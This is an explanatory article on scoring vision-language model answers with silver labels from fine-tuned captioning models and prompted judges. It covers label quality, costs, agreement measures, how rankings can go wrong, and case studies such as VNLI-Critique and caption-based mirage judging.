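# Scoring model answers with silver labels from a fine-tuned captioning model

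## What silver labels are and how a captioning model produces them

A silver label is a judgement that a model makes in place of a human expert and that no expert has checked individually. Researchers and developers use silver labels to score other models when there are more answers than experts can read. They often need them for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Such a model may describe an X-ray, explain what a road sign permits or write a long caption for a photograph. A program cannot mark these answers against a key, because a good answer can take many forms and a bad one may be only partly wrong, so someone who knows the subject has to judge them.

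Suppose an evaluator wants to compare ten systems on 1,000 medical images. That makes 10,000 free-text answers, and the specialists who can judge them may have time for only a few hundred. The gap was wider in *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese benchmark of written health consultations. Physicians settled 997 judgements about whether a response met a given criterion. The full comparison covered 18 models, with three responses from each and two versions of the criteria, and a language model made the 110,808 judgements it needed.

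When experts are scarce, they can label a small set of examples, and a captioning model fine-tuned on that set can label the rest. A captioning model writes a description of an image, video or sound. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples for one task. No published evaluation appears to combine every part of this method, though several come close. Some use a fine-tuned labeller (the model that produces the silver labels), and others use a prompted judge, a general model that receives scoring instructions but no extra training.

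### Gold, silver and bronze

The names come from a loose scale of label quality. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, a benchmark of product listings from Amazon, define its three grades by how the labels come about:

- Gold labels are those that trusted experts have verified and adjudicated by hand. They approach 100% accuracy and cost the most.
- Silver labels come from a reliable automatic procedure, or from a consensus of annotators, without a full human check. Some errors remain.
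- Bronze labels come from rules of thumb, dictionary lookups or weak models. They are quick to make and contain many errors.

Scarinci and colleagues' own dataset mixes these grades. Seven models, with three prompts each, voted on whether 12,726 product descriptions supported a stated attribute, such as a colour or a material. In 1,416 cases the majority contradicted the label assigned by the dataset's generator, and an expert decided. An expert also reviewed a sample of 400 from the other 11,310 labels and overturned 12; the rest stood without review. Scarinci and colleagues estimate from this that 97.9% of the final labels are correct, but they still call the set silver. Not all silver labels are this accurate, and a user can't tell from the name which ones are. *CroissantMiner* (2026), which extracts dataset descriptions from research papers, published 500 records that a model had filled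 in without human review, alongside a set that people had validated. It warned users against treating the two as equivalent.

Gold labels are also imperfect, because experts disagree. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, asked three experts at a time whether a model's answer about an image was correct. At first, all three agreed on 61% of answers. After the team rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions, all three agreed on 75%, and a majority vote settled the rest. Agreement with human labels also depends on who provides them. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's scores for 1,600 text summaries with the ratings of two human panels. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Anyone who claims that silver labels match human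 labels therefore needs to specify which humans.

### What the labels cost

Hourly rates for experts vary widely. The job board AITraining.jobs tracked advertised pay from 7 November to 4 December 2026 for *The AI Training Rate Card*. The median for medicine and nursing ranged from $37 an hour on the lowest-paying platform to $180 on the highest. Mercor, a company that hires experts to train and grade models, said its rate averaged $86 an hour across all its work (Fortune, January 2026). Research teams can pay more. Yasunaga and colleagues offered their experts $250 an hour, and *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

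Prices per label are more useful for planning. *ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians $4 per instance judged. Work that involves writing costs more. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians spent an average of 17.7 minutes on each accepted rubric (a list of scoring criteria for one case). At $100 an hour, that is about $29.50 per rubric, compared with 2 cents for one written by a language model.

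But machine labels are not always cheap. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimated a cost of at most a quarter of a cent per example for a model on the evaluator's own hardware, but about 36 cents for GPT-5.2 Pro, a top commercial model. Having three crowdworkers label an example cost 41 pence, so GPT-5.2 Pro saved rather little. Scarinci and colleagues paid 2.3 cents per product for all 21 machine votes and estimated that a human label would cost 10 to 50 cents.

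For the 10,000 answers in the example above, physicians at *ProMedical*'s rate would cost $40,000. A model would cost between $25 and $3,600 at the two prices for sentiment labels, and a gold set of 500 answers would add $2,000. These figures are rough because the model prices are for short texts and would differ for images, and fine-tuning would cost extra.

### The method step by step

With 10,000 answers and a budget for 500 expert labels, an evaluator could proceed as follows.

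1. Experts label 500 answers, drawn at random from all the systems under evaluation. In the simplest case each label is "accept" or "reject".
2. The evaluator fine-tunes a captioning model on 300 of these and holds back the other 200 as an audit sample, a random subset that will receive both a gold and a silver label.
3. The fine-tuned model labels the audit sample, and the evaluator counts where it departs from the experts.
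4. If the error rates are tolerable, the model labels the 9,500 answers that no expert has seen.
5. The evaluator averages the labels for each system. The share of a system's answers that the labeller accepts is its silver score.

The audit sample must be kept out of training, because a model can reproduce labels it was trained on, and agreement on the 300 training answers would therefore overstate the labeller's accuracy. The sample must also be random, because error rates on easy answers do not carry over to hard ones. Even then, 200 answers spread over ten systems leave about 20 for each, which is too few to show whether the labeller is more lenient with one system than with another.

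Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, followed a similar sequence with text. Human annotators labelled 150 passages according to whether a scientific article had used a given language model or only mentioned it. A prompted model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then labelled 1,500 passages, and its labels reached an F1 score of 0.94 against the gold set. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives it finds; 1 is perfect.) Dunivin next fine-tuned SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, on the 1,500 silver labels and ran it over the whole collection. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, SciBERT was right on 89% of passages. The 150 gold labels served only to check DeepSeek. Errors can enter both when DeepSeek labels the passages and when SciBERT is trained on those labels,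 so it makes sense to check each stage separately.

*TVPara* (2026), a dataset of captions for speech in television series, is closer to captioning in the strict sense. An audio model drafted captions of how people spoke, and human annotators removed details the recording did not support and added missing ones. The team then fine-tuned the model on the corrected captions and used it to draft captions for the remaining recordings.

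### Writing a reference or giving a verdict

A captioning model can produce silver labels in two ways, and they need different training data.

In reference labelling, the model writes a description of the image, which is the task it was built for, and a separate tool compares each system's answer with that description. Experts write or correct captions, and the evaluator fine-tunes the model on those. The same description serves every system, so 1,000 descriptions are enough for 10,000 answers. The comparison is a weak point. Older metrics count the words and phrases that two texts share, and Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) point out in *RubiCap* that this rewards similar wording over accurate description. *TVPara* instead uses a language model to compare captions. It extracts the emotion, pace, pitch and volume from both captions and scores how closely they match from 0 to 4.

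Reference labelling also carries over any fault in the description. If the labeller overlooks a small fracture, every system that correctly mentions it will seem to have invented it. To guard against this, *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models* (2026) reconciled two drafts of each of its 1,428 test captions against the video frames and had a model from a different family audit a sample. (A model family is a group of models that share a developer, a base model or much of their training data.) An audit by another model may catch errors, but the captions are still silver labels, not gold ones.

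In verdict labelling, the evaluator retrains the captioning model to judge answers directly instead of describing the image. The model takes an image and an answer, usually with the question, and returns "accept", "reject" or a score. Its training examples are answers that experts have judged, including many wrong ones. The evaluator usually adds a small output layer to the base model so that it produces a number instead of text. The retrained model can credit a correct detail that no reference mentions, but it has to run once for every answer, and it is harder to check why it gave a particular verdict.

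Prompted judges are easier to set up than retrained ones. Yasunaga and colleagues tested only prompted models because few trained scorers for images were public in early 2025. The best model picked the better of two answers 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On long captions and instructions about images, where models had to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, the best figure was 63.5%. Those models are now two years old. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, used GPT-5 mini as a prompted judge and found that it agreed with a human annotator on 96.5% of 200 free-form answers. The judge was given the correct answer as well as the image, which probably made its task much easier, and the annotator was one of the paper's authors, not a clinician.

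### How to measure agreement

For example, experts might accept 120 answers in an audit sample of 200. The labeller might accept 108 of those 120 and 20 of the 80 that the experts reject.

| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller accepts | 108 | 20 | 128 |
| Labeller rejects | 12 | 60 | 72 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the labeller accepts, which is 108 / 120 = 0.90 here. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 60 / 80 = 0.75. This labeller is lenient, since it accepts a quarter of the wrong answers. The specificity estimate is based on only 80 answers, so its margin of error is nearly ten percentage points either way.

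Raw agreement is the share of answers on which both sides give the same label: (108 + 60) / 200 = 0.84. Some of that would occur by luck. The labeller accepts 64% of answers and the experts accept 60%, so if both chose at random at those rates they would agree to accept 0.64 × 0.60 = 0.384 of the time and to reject 0.36 × 0.40 = 0.144 of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.528. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the labeller covers:

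kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) ≈ 0.66

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on the labeller. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same but experts accept 90% of the answers in the sample, raw agreement rises to 0.885 and kappa drops to about 0.50. Evaluators should therefore report sensitivity and specificity alongside kappa.

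Whether 0.66 is good depends on how well people agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 language models as judges and reported an average kappa of 0.801 between human raters. Its first step required a judge's scores to correlate with human scores at 0.80 or more. 36 judges passed, but only 27 of them reached the top tier on kappa. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a judge that always marks one grade too high can still do well on it.

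Prompted models used to fall far short of experts on specialist material. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave four leading models the guidelines that experts had used in finance, biomedicine and law, and reported the results in *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* On average, the models matched between 57% and 68% of the expert labels. Two years later this has changed, at least for health consultations. Qwen3.8-27B, the prompted grader that Hisada and colleagues chose, reached a kappa of 0.70 against their gold labels, while two physicians judging independently reached 0.51 with each other.

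That comparison favours the grader, because the gold labels came from a further review that resolved the physicians' differences, and it is easier to agree with a settled view than with one colleague. Against the same gold labels, the two sets of physician judgements scored 0.858 and 0.898 on balanced F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met"), and the grader scored 0.851. This second comparison favours the physicians, because their judgements went into the gold labels. It is therefore unclear from the data whether the grader or the physicians judged better.

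### Why agreement, scores and rankings can come apart

An evaluator may want to know whether a particular answer is right, how good a system is, or which of several systems is best. A labeller can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

In the table, the labeller is wrong about 32 of 200 answers, but the silver score (64%) is close to the gold score (60%) because the 20 false acceptances and 12 false rejections partly cancel. With 16 of each, the two scores would be equal. With 32 false acceptances and no false rejections, the silver score would be 76%. Raw agreement is 0.84 in all three cases.

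In Hisada and colleagues' results, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B were almost level on single judgements, with balanced F1 scores of 0.850 and 0.851. But when the team added up the judgements to score each consultation, Claude's scores were off by 0.187 on average and Qwen's by 0.144. Small models can be far more lenient. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two prompted judges gave scores averaging 23.0 and 9.5 points above the human ratings. Their scores also correlated better with each other than either set did with the human ratings, so the judges' agreement was not evidence of accuracy.

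Silver labels can give wrong scores and still rank systems correctly. Suppose the labeller has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75 for every system. A system with a gold score of 30% then gets a silver score of 44.5%, and one with 90% gets 83.5%. The weaker system's score is too high and the stronger one's is too low, but their order is unchanged, and an evaluator who knows the error rates can correct the scores. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) reports label errors that changed the scores but not the order of the conditions. Rankings can also stay similar when many individual labels change. When Hisada and colleagues adapted translated criteria to Japanese healthcare, 17.7% of the verdicts on reworded criteria flipped, even for identical responses. The ranking of the 18 models stayed similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.817, where 1 means the same order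 and −1 the reverse.

Silver scores can rank systems in the wrong order when the labeller's error rates differ between systems. Let system A be the one in the table, with a gold score of 60% and a silver score of 64%. System B is better, with a gold score of 64%, but its mistakes are easier to spot, so the labeller rejects 90% of them, compared with 75% of A's. B's silver score is then 61.2%, which is lower than A's. Raw agreement on B's answers is 0.90, higher than on A's, so checking agreement alone would not reveal the problem.

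Evidence from real comparisons is mixed. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), prompted judges generally picked the same best system as clinical specialists, but they ordered the others differently and reported wider margins between systems. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites research on 48 judge set-ups in which better individual verdicts did not necessarily produce better rankings. Rankings are least reliable when systems score close together. Scarinci and colleagues advise treating gaps of less than about two points as unresolved on their data, even with an estimated 97.9% of labels correct.

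One cause of unequal treatment is circularity, where a system's errors are marked correct because the labeller makes the same ones. The risk is likely to be highest when the system and the labeller belong to the same model family. Scoring the same outputs against both expert and machine labels can show how large the effect is.

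## Generated captions that take the place of the image

In reference labelling, the tool that compares answers with the caption usually isn't given the image. If the caption leaves something out, this therefore does the most harm to systems whose answers depend on it.

Two projects come close to scoring answers with a fine-tuned captioning model. *TVPara* fine-tuned a captioner but used it to build a dataset, not to score answers. *Rethinking Comprehensive Benchmark for Chart Understanding* (2024) trained a scorer by fine-tuning LLaVA, an open vision-language model, on 45,000 question-answer pairs about charts. One of the resulting models wrote labels and another, ChartAS, scored question-answer pairs. ChartAS and a commercial model, Gemini Pro Vision, then labelled 37,000 more charts and scored the results. But GPT-4o had written the 45,000 training pairs and no person had verified them,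 so ChartAS learned from silver labels. The project also aimed to make more training data, not to compare systems. Neither project can show how well a captioning model trained on expert labels would score answers, so the evidence on captions as substitutes has to come from studies that test one part of the method at a time.

### Machine captions in place of human ones

*Selectively Answering Visual Questions* (Eisenschlos, Maina and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison of human and machine captions. The comparison used about 4,000 questions from VizWiz-VQA, a dataset in which blind people photograph something and ask about it aloud. Up to ten crowdworkers had answered each question. Two language models that could not see images, PaLM 2 Bison and Falcon, received a caption of each photograph and either answered or declined. An answer was correct if it exactly matched any crowdworker's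 answer.

The models first worked from human-written captions. Eisenschlos and colleagues then replaced these with captions from a fine-tuned PaLI-X, a Google vision-language model, and both models did better.

| | Accuracy, human captions | Accuracy, PaLI-X captions | Share answered, human captions | Share answered, PaLI-X captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Bison | 33.6% | 45% | 78.8% | 79% |
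| Falcon | 18.5% | 32% | 87.0% | 96% |

(Accuracy is the share of correct answers among the questions that the model chose to answer.)

Eisenschlos and colleagues looked at examples and found that the PaLI-X captions were usually shorter and concentrated on the most prominent object. Many people in VizWiz ask "What is this?", and a caption that names the object and little else gives a language model the answer directly. PaLI-X may also have been better at reading print, since its best results on this captioning task came with an added text-recognition module.

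These results don't show that the machine captions described the photographs more accurately, because the accuracy figures only compare answers with the crowdworkers' answers. A caption could misdescribe the whole background without lowering the score if the question was about the object in front. The exact-match rule probably helped short captions too. It counted "A system restore" as wrong because the crowdworkers had written "system restore" and similar phrases. When Eisenschlos and colleagues tried looser matching on another model's answers, that model's accuracy rose from 79% to as much as 87%.

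The share of questions Falcon answered is somewhat suspicious. At least one crowdworker considered the question answerable in only 75% of cases. In the rest, the photograph was often too poor. Falcon answered 96% of questions when it had the PaLI-X captions, so at least 21% of all questions received an answer that no crowdworker thought the photograph could support. With human captions, the figure was at least 12%. The difference is possibly because a short, confidently worded caption hides blur or bad framing. A person describing the same photograph might mention the blur, which would give the language model a reason to decline.

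In this experiment, the models that gave the answers used the captions as evidence. An evaluator who uses captions to score answers faces the same problem, because the scoring model has no way to distinguish a careful caption from a confident guess. In *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of captions for product photographs, blind people who rely on captions reported frozen shrimp described as frozen chicken and garlic powder as turmeric. Such errors are hard to notice without seeing the photograph because the caption still names the right kind of product. Participants also complained of missing detail, and one said that the caption would only identify "a package of meat".

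### What a caption leaves out

In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much information is lost when a caption replaces an image. They wrote 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, including photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes a robot might see. Each vision-language model answered the questions from the image. It also wrote a caption, and a separate language model answered the same questions from the caption alone.

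The strongest commercial models lost 9.2 to 16.4 percentage points when a caption replaced the image, and open models lost 11 to 32.4. On the robot scenes, the loss sometimes exceeded 40 points. How well a model answered questions about images was a poor predictor of how well it captioned them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored within about a point of each other on standard image questions, yet such pairs could differ by up to 32% on captions. An evaluator who chooses a captioner by its scores on image questions could therefore choose badly. These models are a year old, and current ones may lose less.

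Yang and colleagues also distinguished wrong captions from incomplete ones. On all questions except yes/no ones, the reading model could choose "Cannot answer from the caption". A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one scored 0, and "Cannot answer" scored 1/K + 0.05, where K is the number of real options. With four options that is 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 a random guess would earn on average, so a caption that leaves something out scores better than one that misleads. Even with no caption, the reading model, Qwen2.5 72B, chose "Cannot answer" only about 93% of the time and guessed on the rest.

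Without such an option, omitted and invented facts look alike. *Closing the Verification Loop* (2026) scores captions of sound in a similar way, with a language model that answers questions from the caption alone, and a low score there can mean either fault. The difference matters to an evaluator because an invented detail can make a wrong answer look right if a system invents the same thing, while an omitted detail mostly makes right answers look wrong.

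For example, a blind person might photograph a packet of mince and ask what it is. The packet is labelled "turkey", but the captioning model generates "a package of meat on a kitchen counter". System A answers "turkey mince", which is correct and useful. System B answers "a package of meat". A tool that compares the answers with the caption rejects A's answer because the caption doesn't mention turkey, while B's answer matches word for word.

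These errors can change how models rank. Suppose there are 100 questions, the caption has the detail needed to answer 85 of them, and model A is good at reading small print, unlike model B. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the tool's only error is to reject correct answers that the caption doesn't support, and that it rejects all of them.

| | Correct where the caption has the detail (85 questions) | Correct where it does not (15 questions) | Gold score | Silver score |
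|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 66 | 14 | 80% | 66% |
| System B | 68 | 2 | 70% | 68% |

A scores ten points higher than B with gold labels but two points lower with silver labels. The labeller's specificity is perfect for both systems, but its sensitivity is 0.83 (66/80) for A and 0.97 (68/70) for B.

A "cannot tell" option does not solve this by itself. If the evaluator drops the 15 questions that the caption can't settle, A scores 66/85 = 77.6% and B scores 68/85 = 80%, which is still the wrong order because A's advantage lies in the dropped questions. The option is useful if experts then judge the answers to those questions. They would need to judge 30 of the 200 answers, and the scores would return to 80% for A and 70% for B.

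The tool could instead accept details that the caption neither supports nor contradicts. A's correct answers would then pass, but so would invented details. *Omni-Captioner* (2025) describes this difficulty for detailed captions of video and sound. Its test includes a "Not Given" choice for each blank, which helps catch wrong information about something in the recording. The test can't reliably penalise content that seems unrelated to the recording, because some of that content is in the recording but missing from the reference.

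A more direct remedy is to tell the captioning model what the questions will be about. Yang and colleagues include a prompt that lists the kinds of detail to cover, such as colour, position and text. *BLUEX Revisited* (2025) used "context-aware" captions for Brazilian university entrance questions whose answer options were all images. Most of the language models gained at least ten points on these questions with the captions. Larger models tended to gain more, so the value of a caption also depends on the model that reads it. However, the more the captioner is told about the question, the greater the risk that it takes the answer from the question's text instead of the image.

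### A store of 14,589 captions

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) faced this risk on a large scale in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They studied what happens when a vision-language model gets a question with the wrong image. Many models answer as if the right image were there, a failure known as mirage. They paired each test question with its proper image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field (another chest X-ray, say) and a wrong image from a different field. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each response was a mirage.

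A response to a wrong image did not count as a mirage if it pointed out the problem or described what the image really showed. To let the judge check this, Ahmed and colleagues gave it a caption for each image. They used one fixed caption for all the black images and generated the other 14,589 by prompting Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, which they did not fine-tune.

The model had to write a single noun phrase of at most twelve words, naming the type of image and the main subject. The phrase could not include a finding, a diagnosis, any text in the image, a question or an answer. For 8,071 captions, the prompt also listed up to eight other questions about the same image from the source dataset, with their answers, to help the model recognise the subject. The prompt never included the benchmark's own question about that image or the answer to it.

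The extra questions probably made the captions more accurate, but they could also leak answers. If one of these questions mentions a fractured wrist, the captioner can write "X-ray of a fractured wrist" without having seen the fracture. Ahmed and colleagues checked for captions containing an answer to any question about the image. They found 2,332, or 16%, and kept them all because an answer is often just the subject of the picture. A caption for a photograph of beer bottles needs the word "beer" even if the question is about the type of drink. The count is at best a rough guide to leakage, since matching text catches harmless cases like this one and misses answers given in different words.

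Human review covered a small part of the store. One author compared 300 captions with their images and approved or corrected each. Some images appeared more than once in the benchmark, so this verified 1,063 entries, 16 of which needed correction. The remaining 13,526, or 93%, went into use as Qwen wrote them. A correction rate of 1.5% is low, but it applies to the rest only if the reviewed captions were a random sample. A reviewer who sees a finished caption may also be more forgiving than one who first writes a description and then compares the two.

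The captioner belongs to the Qwen family, as did five of the 15 trained configurations under evaluation. Ahmed and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated part of the judging with images in place of captions, using 12,000 responses to black or wrong images from four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The judge gave the same verdict in 97.9% of cases (kappa 0.951). Agreement was lowest, at 95.5%, for wrong images from the same field, which are the hardest to distinguish in a twelve-word caption. The captions produced slightly more mirage verdicts than the images did (162 responses were judged mirages only with captions, and 93 only with images), so they did not favour these Qwen models. Because no other family was checked, the comparison can't show whether the captions affected Qwen's verdicts differently from those of other models.

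The check also provides little evidence about whether the judge was right, since the same judge gave both sets of verdicts. In a separate test, two people labelled 420 responses, and a third settled their disagreements. After the sample was weighted to match the full set, the judge found mirages in 39.0% of cases and the annotators in 24.6%. Kappa was 0.63. The gap arose partly because the judge counted garbled responses as mirages and the annotators did not. When Ahmed and colleagues counted those responses as mirages in the human labels too, kappa rose to 0.84. These two tests suggest that the captions added much less error than the judge and its rules did.

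The main text reports that the human labels preserved the ranking of the five configurations in this test, but the appendix results contradict this. The people gave the original, untrained model the highest mirage rate, while the judge gave it the third-highest, below two trained versions. The people and the judge agreed on which two configurations were best.

These captions worked well for a coarse task. A twelve-word caption is enough to show that an image is an invoice and not a chest X-ray, but it would rarely be enough to judge whether a detailed answer about the X-ray is correct. To measure accuracy on the proper images, Ahmed and colleagues instead had another judge compare the responses with the answers from the source datasets.

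### Captions checked against the video

Longer captions contain more claims that can be wrong. *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models* found this in the captions of an earlier surgical benchmark, MedVidBench. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had written those captions, and most had never been checked against the video. For MedVidBench-v2, the team replaced them with captions written from the video frames and checked each one in a separate step.

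To measure the improvement, the team gave GPT-6.1-Sol, a later model that had written none of the captions, samples of the old and new ones with up to twelve frames per clip. GPT-6.1-Sol checked them for substantive errors, such as the wrong instrument, action or body part. A second reviewer then tried to defend each flagged caption, and an error counted only if this reviewer also found the caption wrong. The second reviewer confirmed 86 of the 102 flags.

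| Captions | Share with a substantive error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original, by GPT-4.1 | 13.3% | 10.0–17.6% |
| Original, by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.7% | 8.7–15.7% |
| Rewritten, training set | 2.7% | 1.1–6.8% |
| Rewritten, test set | 0.6% | 0.2–2.2% |

The original captions were least accurate when describing separate stretches of a video, where about one in five contained errors. Some described the wrong object. One described a surgical hook dissecting tissue, although the marked area of the frame contained no instrument. If an evaluator had used that caption as the reference, a system that correctly reported only tissue would have lost marks.

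The rewritten test captions had fewer errors than the training captions, perhaps because the team drafted each test caption twice. The true error rates are probably higher than the table shows, because twelve frames can miss a brief action and the audit relied on models throughout, with no surgeon to catch a mistake that both reviewers shared. The audit also looked mainly for false statements, so a caption that correctly describes one instrument and ignores another could pass. Captions that would cause correct answers to fail may therefore be more common than the 0.6% error rate suggests.

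The benchmark's own results suggest that scores may depend a good deal on which details the reference captions include. A language model scored each system's captions against the references for correctness, completeness and three other qualities. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 54.1 before training on MedVidBench-v2 and 73.9 after. GPT-6 Luna, the best model without that training, scored 60.6. Some of the small model's gain must come from better knowledge of surgery, but its training data included thousands of captions from the same rewriting effort, so it probably also learned which details the references tend to mention. A system without that training can describe the operation correctly and still lose marks for choosing other details.

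### Choosing the model that writes the reference

An evaluator can use a small gold set to choose a labeller for the rest of the data. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *NORA* for short first-person videos in which a system has to propose a reasonable next action. The reference for each clip is more structured than a caption and lists the visible facts, the reasons for acting that those facts provide, and the actions those reasons support. People annotated 190 clips, taking 30 to 45 minutes for each. At that rate, the 1,230 clips that a model later annotated would have taken them 615 to 923 hours.

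Li and colleagues tried two prompted models on the 190 gold clips. GPT-5.4 scored 0.553 out of 1 for agreement with the human annotations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.472. In a review of the annotations, 95.3% of GPT-5.4's passed, compared with 52.6% of Gemini's. The researchers chose GPT-5.4 to annotate the silver set and kept only the clips that passed the review.

A score of 0.553 is modest, but it is hard to interpret precisely because several actions can be reasonable in the same scene. When two people independently annotated 20 of the clips, their agreement on the single best action was only 0.61, though this was a different measure. The comparison between the two models was not fully independent, because both had helped check the human annotations and people revised clips where the models' checks disagreed. Each model therefore had some influence on the gold set later used to score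 it.

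## Detailed image descriptions scored by a fine-tuned model

A labeller that gives verdicts works from the image, so it doesn't depend on a caption that may leave something out. The closest published example may be VNLI-Critique, which Gordon, Bitton and colleagues (2025) presented in *Unblocking Fine-Grained Evaluation of Detailed Captions*. It checks long image descriptions one sentence at a time. They tested it on DOCCI-Critique, a set of descriptions by 14 systems in which people had checked every sentence.

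### The human verdicts

The photographs come from *DOCCI* (Onoe, Rane and colleagues, 2024), a collection of about 15,000 images with long human-written descriptions. One researcher and his family took the photographs and arranged many of them to test known weaknesses of image models, such as counting and the position of objects. Gordon and colleagues used 100 of the images and had fourteen vision-language models each write a paragraph about every one, which gave 1,400 descriptions containing 10,216 sentences in total.

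Five people rated each sentence as supported by the image, contradicted by it, not settled by it, or containing nothing to assess. A sentence counted as incorrect if a majority chose "contradicted" or "not settled". The raters also explained each error. For example, when one system described eight flamingos in a row, several raters wrote that there were eleven.

The raters were crowdworkers paid $20 an hour, not specialists. They were probably qualified enough for simple tasks such as counting flamingos, but the results may not carry over to X-rays. *PaliGemma 2* (Steiner, Pinto et al., 2024) used the same rating procedure earlier and reported agreement of 0.84 on whether the image supported a sentence.

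### How the labeller works

VNLI-Critique is a fine-tuned version of PaliGemma 2, an open vision-language model from Google with about 10 billion parameters. PaliGemma 2 uses an image encoder, SigLIP, to turn the picture into a form that its language model, Gemma 2, can process. Google designed it for fine-tuning, and its original training included captioning.

To make the training data, Gordon and colleagues generated captions with more than 70 variants of PaliGemma 2. Each variant was trained on DOCCI's training descriptions under different settings, so the captions varied in style and in their mistakes. People then rated the sentences by the procedure described above.

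To judge a sentence, the labeller receives the image, the sentence, and the description that precedes it. The earlier text is included because a sentence such as "They are standing in a body of water" is unclear on its own. The labeller answers "Yes" or "No", and its relative confidence in the two answers gives a score between 0 and 1.

A second prompt states that a sentence is inaccurate and asks the labeller why. On known errors from DOCCI-Critique, people judged 73% of the labeller's explanations correct, about the same as for GPT-4o. The explanations make rejections easier to check, but because the prompt always states that there is an error, the labeller may also invent a reason for rejecting a correct sentence.

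Fine-tuning took 90 minutes on 128 chips and cost about $230. The human ratings almost certainly cost more. At $20 an hour and 30 seconds per rating, five ratings for each of the 10,216 benchmark sentences would cost about $8,500.

Sentence verdicts can be combined into a score for each system in three ways. Suppose a system describes one image in two sentences, both correct, and another in ten sentences, five of them correct.

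- The share of correct sentences overall is 7 out of 12, or 58%.
- The average share of correct sentences per description is 75%, because the two descriptions count equally.
- The share of descriptions with no errors at all is 50%.

### Agreement on single sentences

The table gives macro-F1, another name for the balanced F1 used earlier. M-HalDetect is an outside test of image descriptions, and CHOCOLATE is an outside test of chart descriptions.

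| | DOCCI-Critique | M-HalDetect | CHOCOLATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNLI-Critique (fine-tuned) | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| PaliGemma 2 (without this training) | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash (prompted) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (prompted) | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Fine-tuning turned a model that was useless for this task into the best of the group on DOCCI-Critique, where it led by nine points. On M-HalDetect it was only one point ahead of a small prompted model, and on charts it scored below all three prompted judges. A labeller fine-tuned on one kind of image may therefore not have the same advantage on another.

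The result on DOCCI-Critique may also be too favourable. Gordon and colleagues say the training captions were separate from the benchmark, but later describe the labeller as trained on DOCCI-Critique. The later description may just be imprecise, but they don't specify which images the training captions described. Steiner and colleagues had earlier collected human ratings of captions by DOCCI-trained PaliGemma 2 models for the same 100 images, and these ratings may have been included in the training set. If so, the labeller could have learned facts about the test images, such as the number of flamingos. The M-HalDetect result is therefore a safer guide to the labeller's accuracy.

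Gordon and colleagues also ran the labeller on two large collections of machine-written captions and asked people to check the sentences it rejected. Of the rejected sentences, 15% were correct in one collection and 24% in the other.

### Agreement on scores and rankings

The labeller ranked the 14 systems in almost the same order as people did. For the overall share of correct sentences, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.979, where 1 means identical order. The labeller put four of the 91 possible pairs of systems in the wrong order.

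Two prompted judges ranked the systems about as well, with correlations of 0.975 for GPT-4o and 0.976 for Gemini-2.0-Flash, although both were much less accurate on single sentences. Fine-tuning made a bigger difference to the scores themselves. The labeller's scores differed from the human ones by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with about 4 for GPT-4o and 9 for Gemini-2.0-Flash, which was too lenient with every system.

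Scores for whole descriptions were less accurate. The table compares the two kinds of score for seven of the systems.

| System | Sentences per description | Correct sentences: people | Correct sentences: labeller | Error-free descriptions: people | Error-free descriptions: labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 97% | 95% | 83% | 73% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 11.8 | 96% | 94% | 68% | 52% |
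| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 12.0 | 95% | 93% | 64% | 43% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.8 | 87% | 88% | 41% | 45% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 6.6 | 83% | 79% | 31% | 27% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 2.0 | 82% | 82% | 71% | 69% |
| PaLI-5B | 10.9 | 67% | 66% | 11% | 9% |

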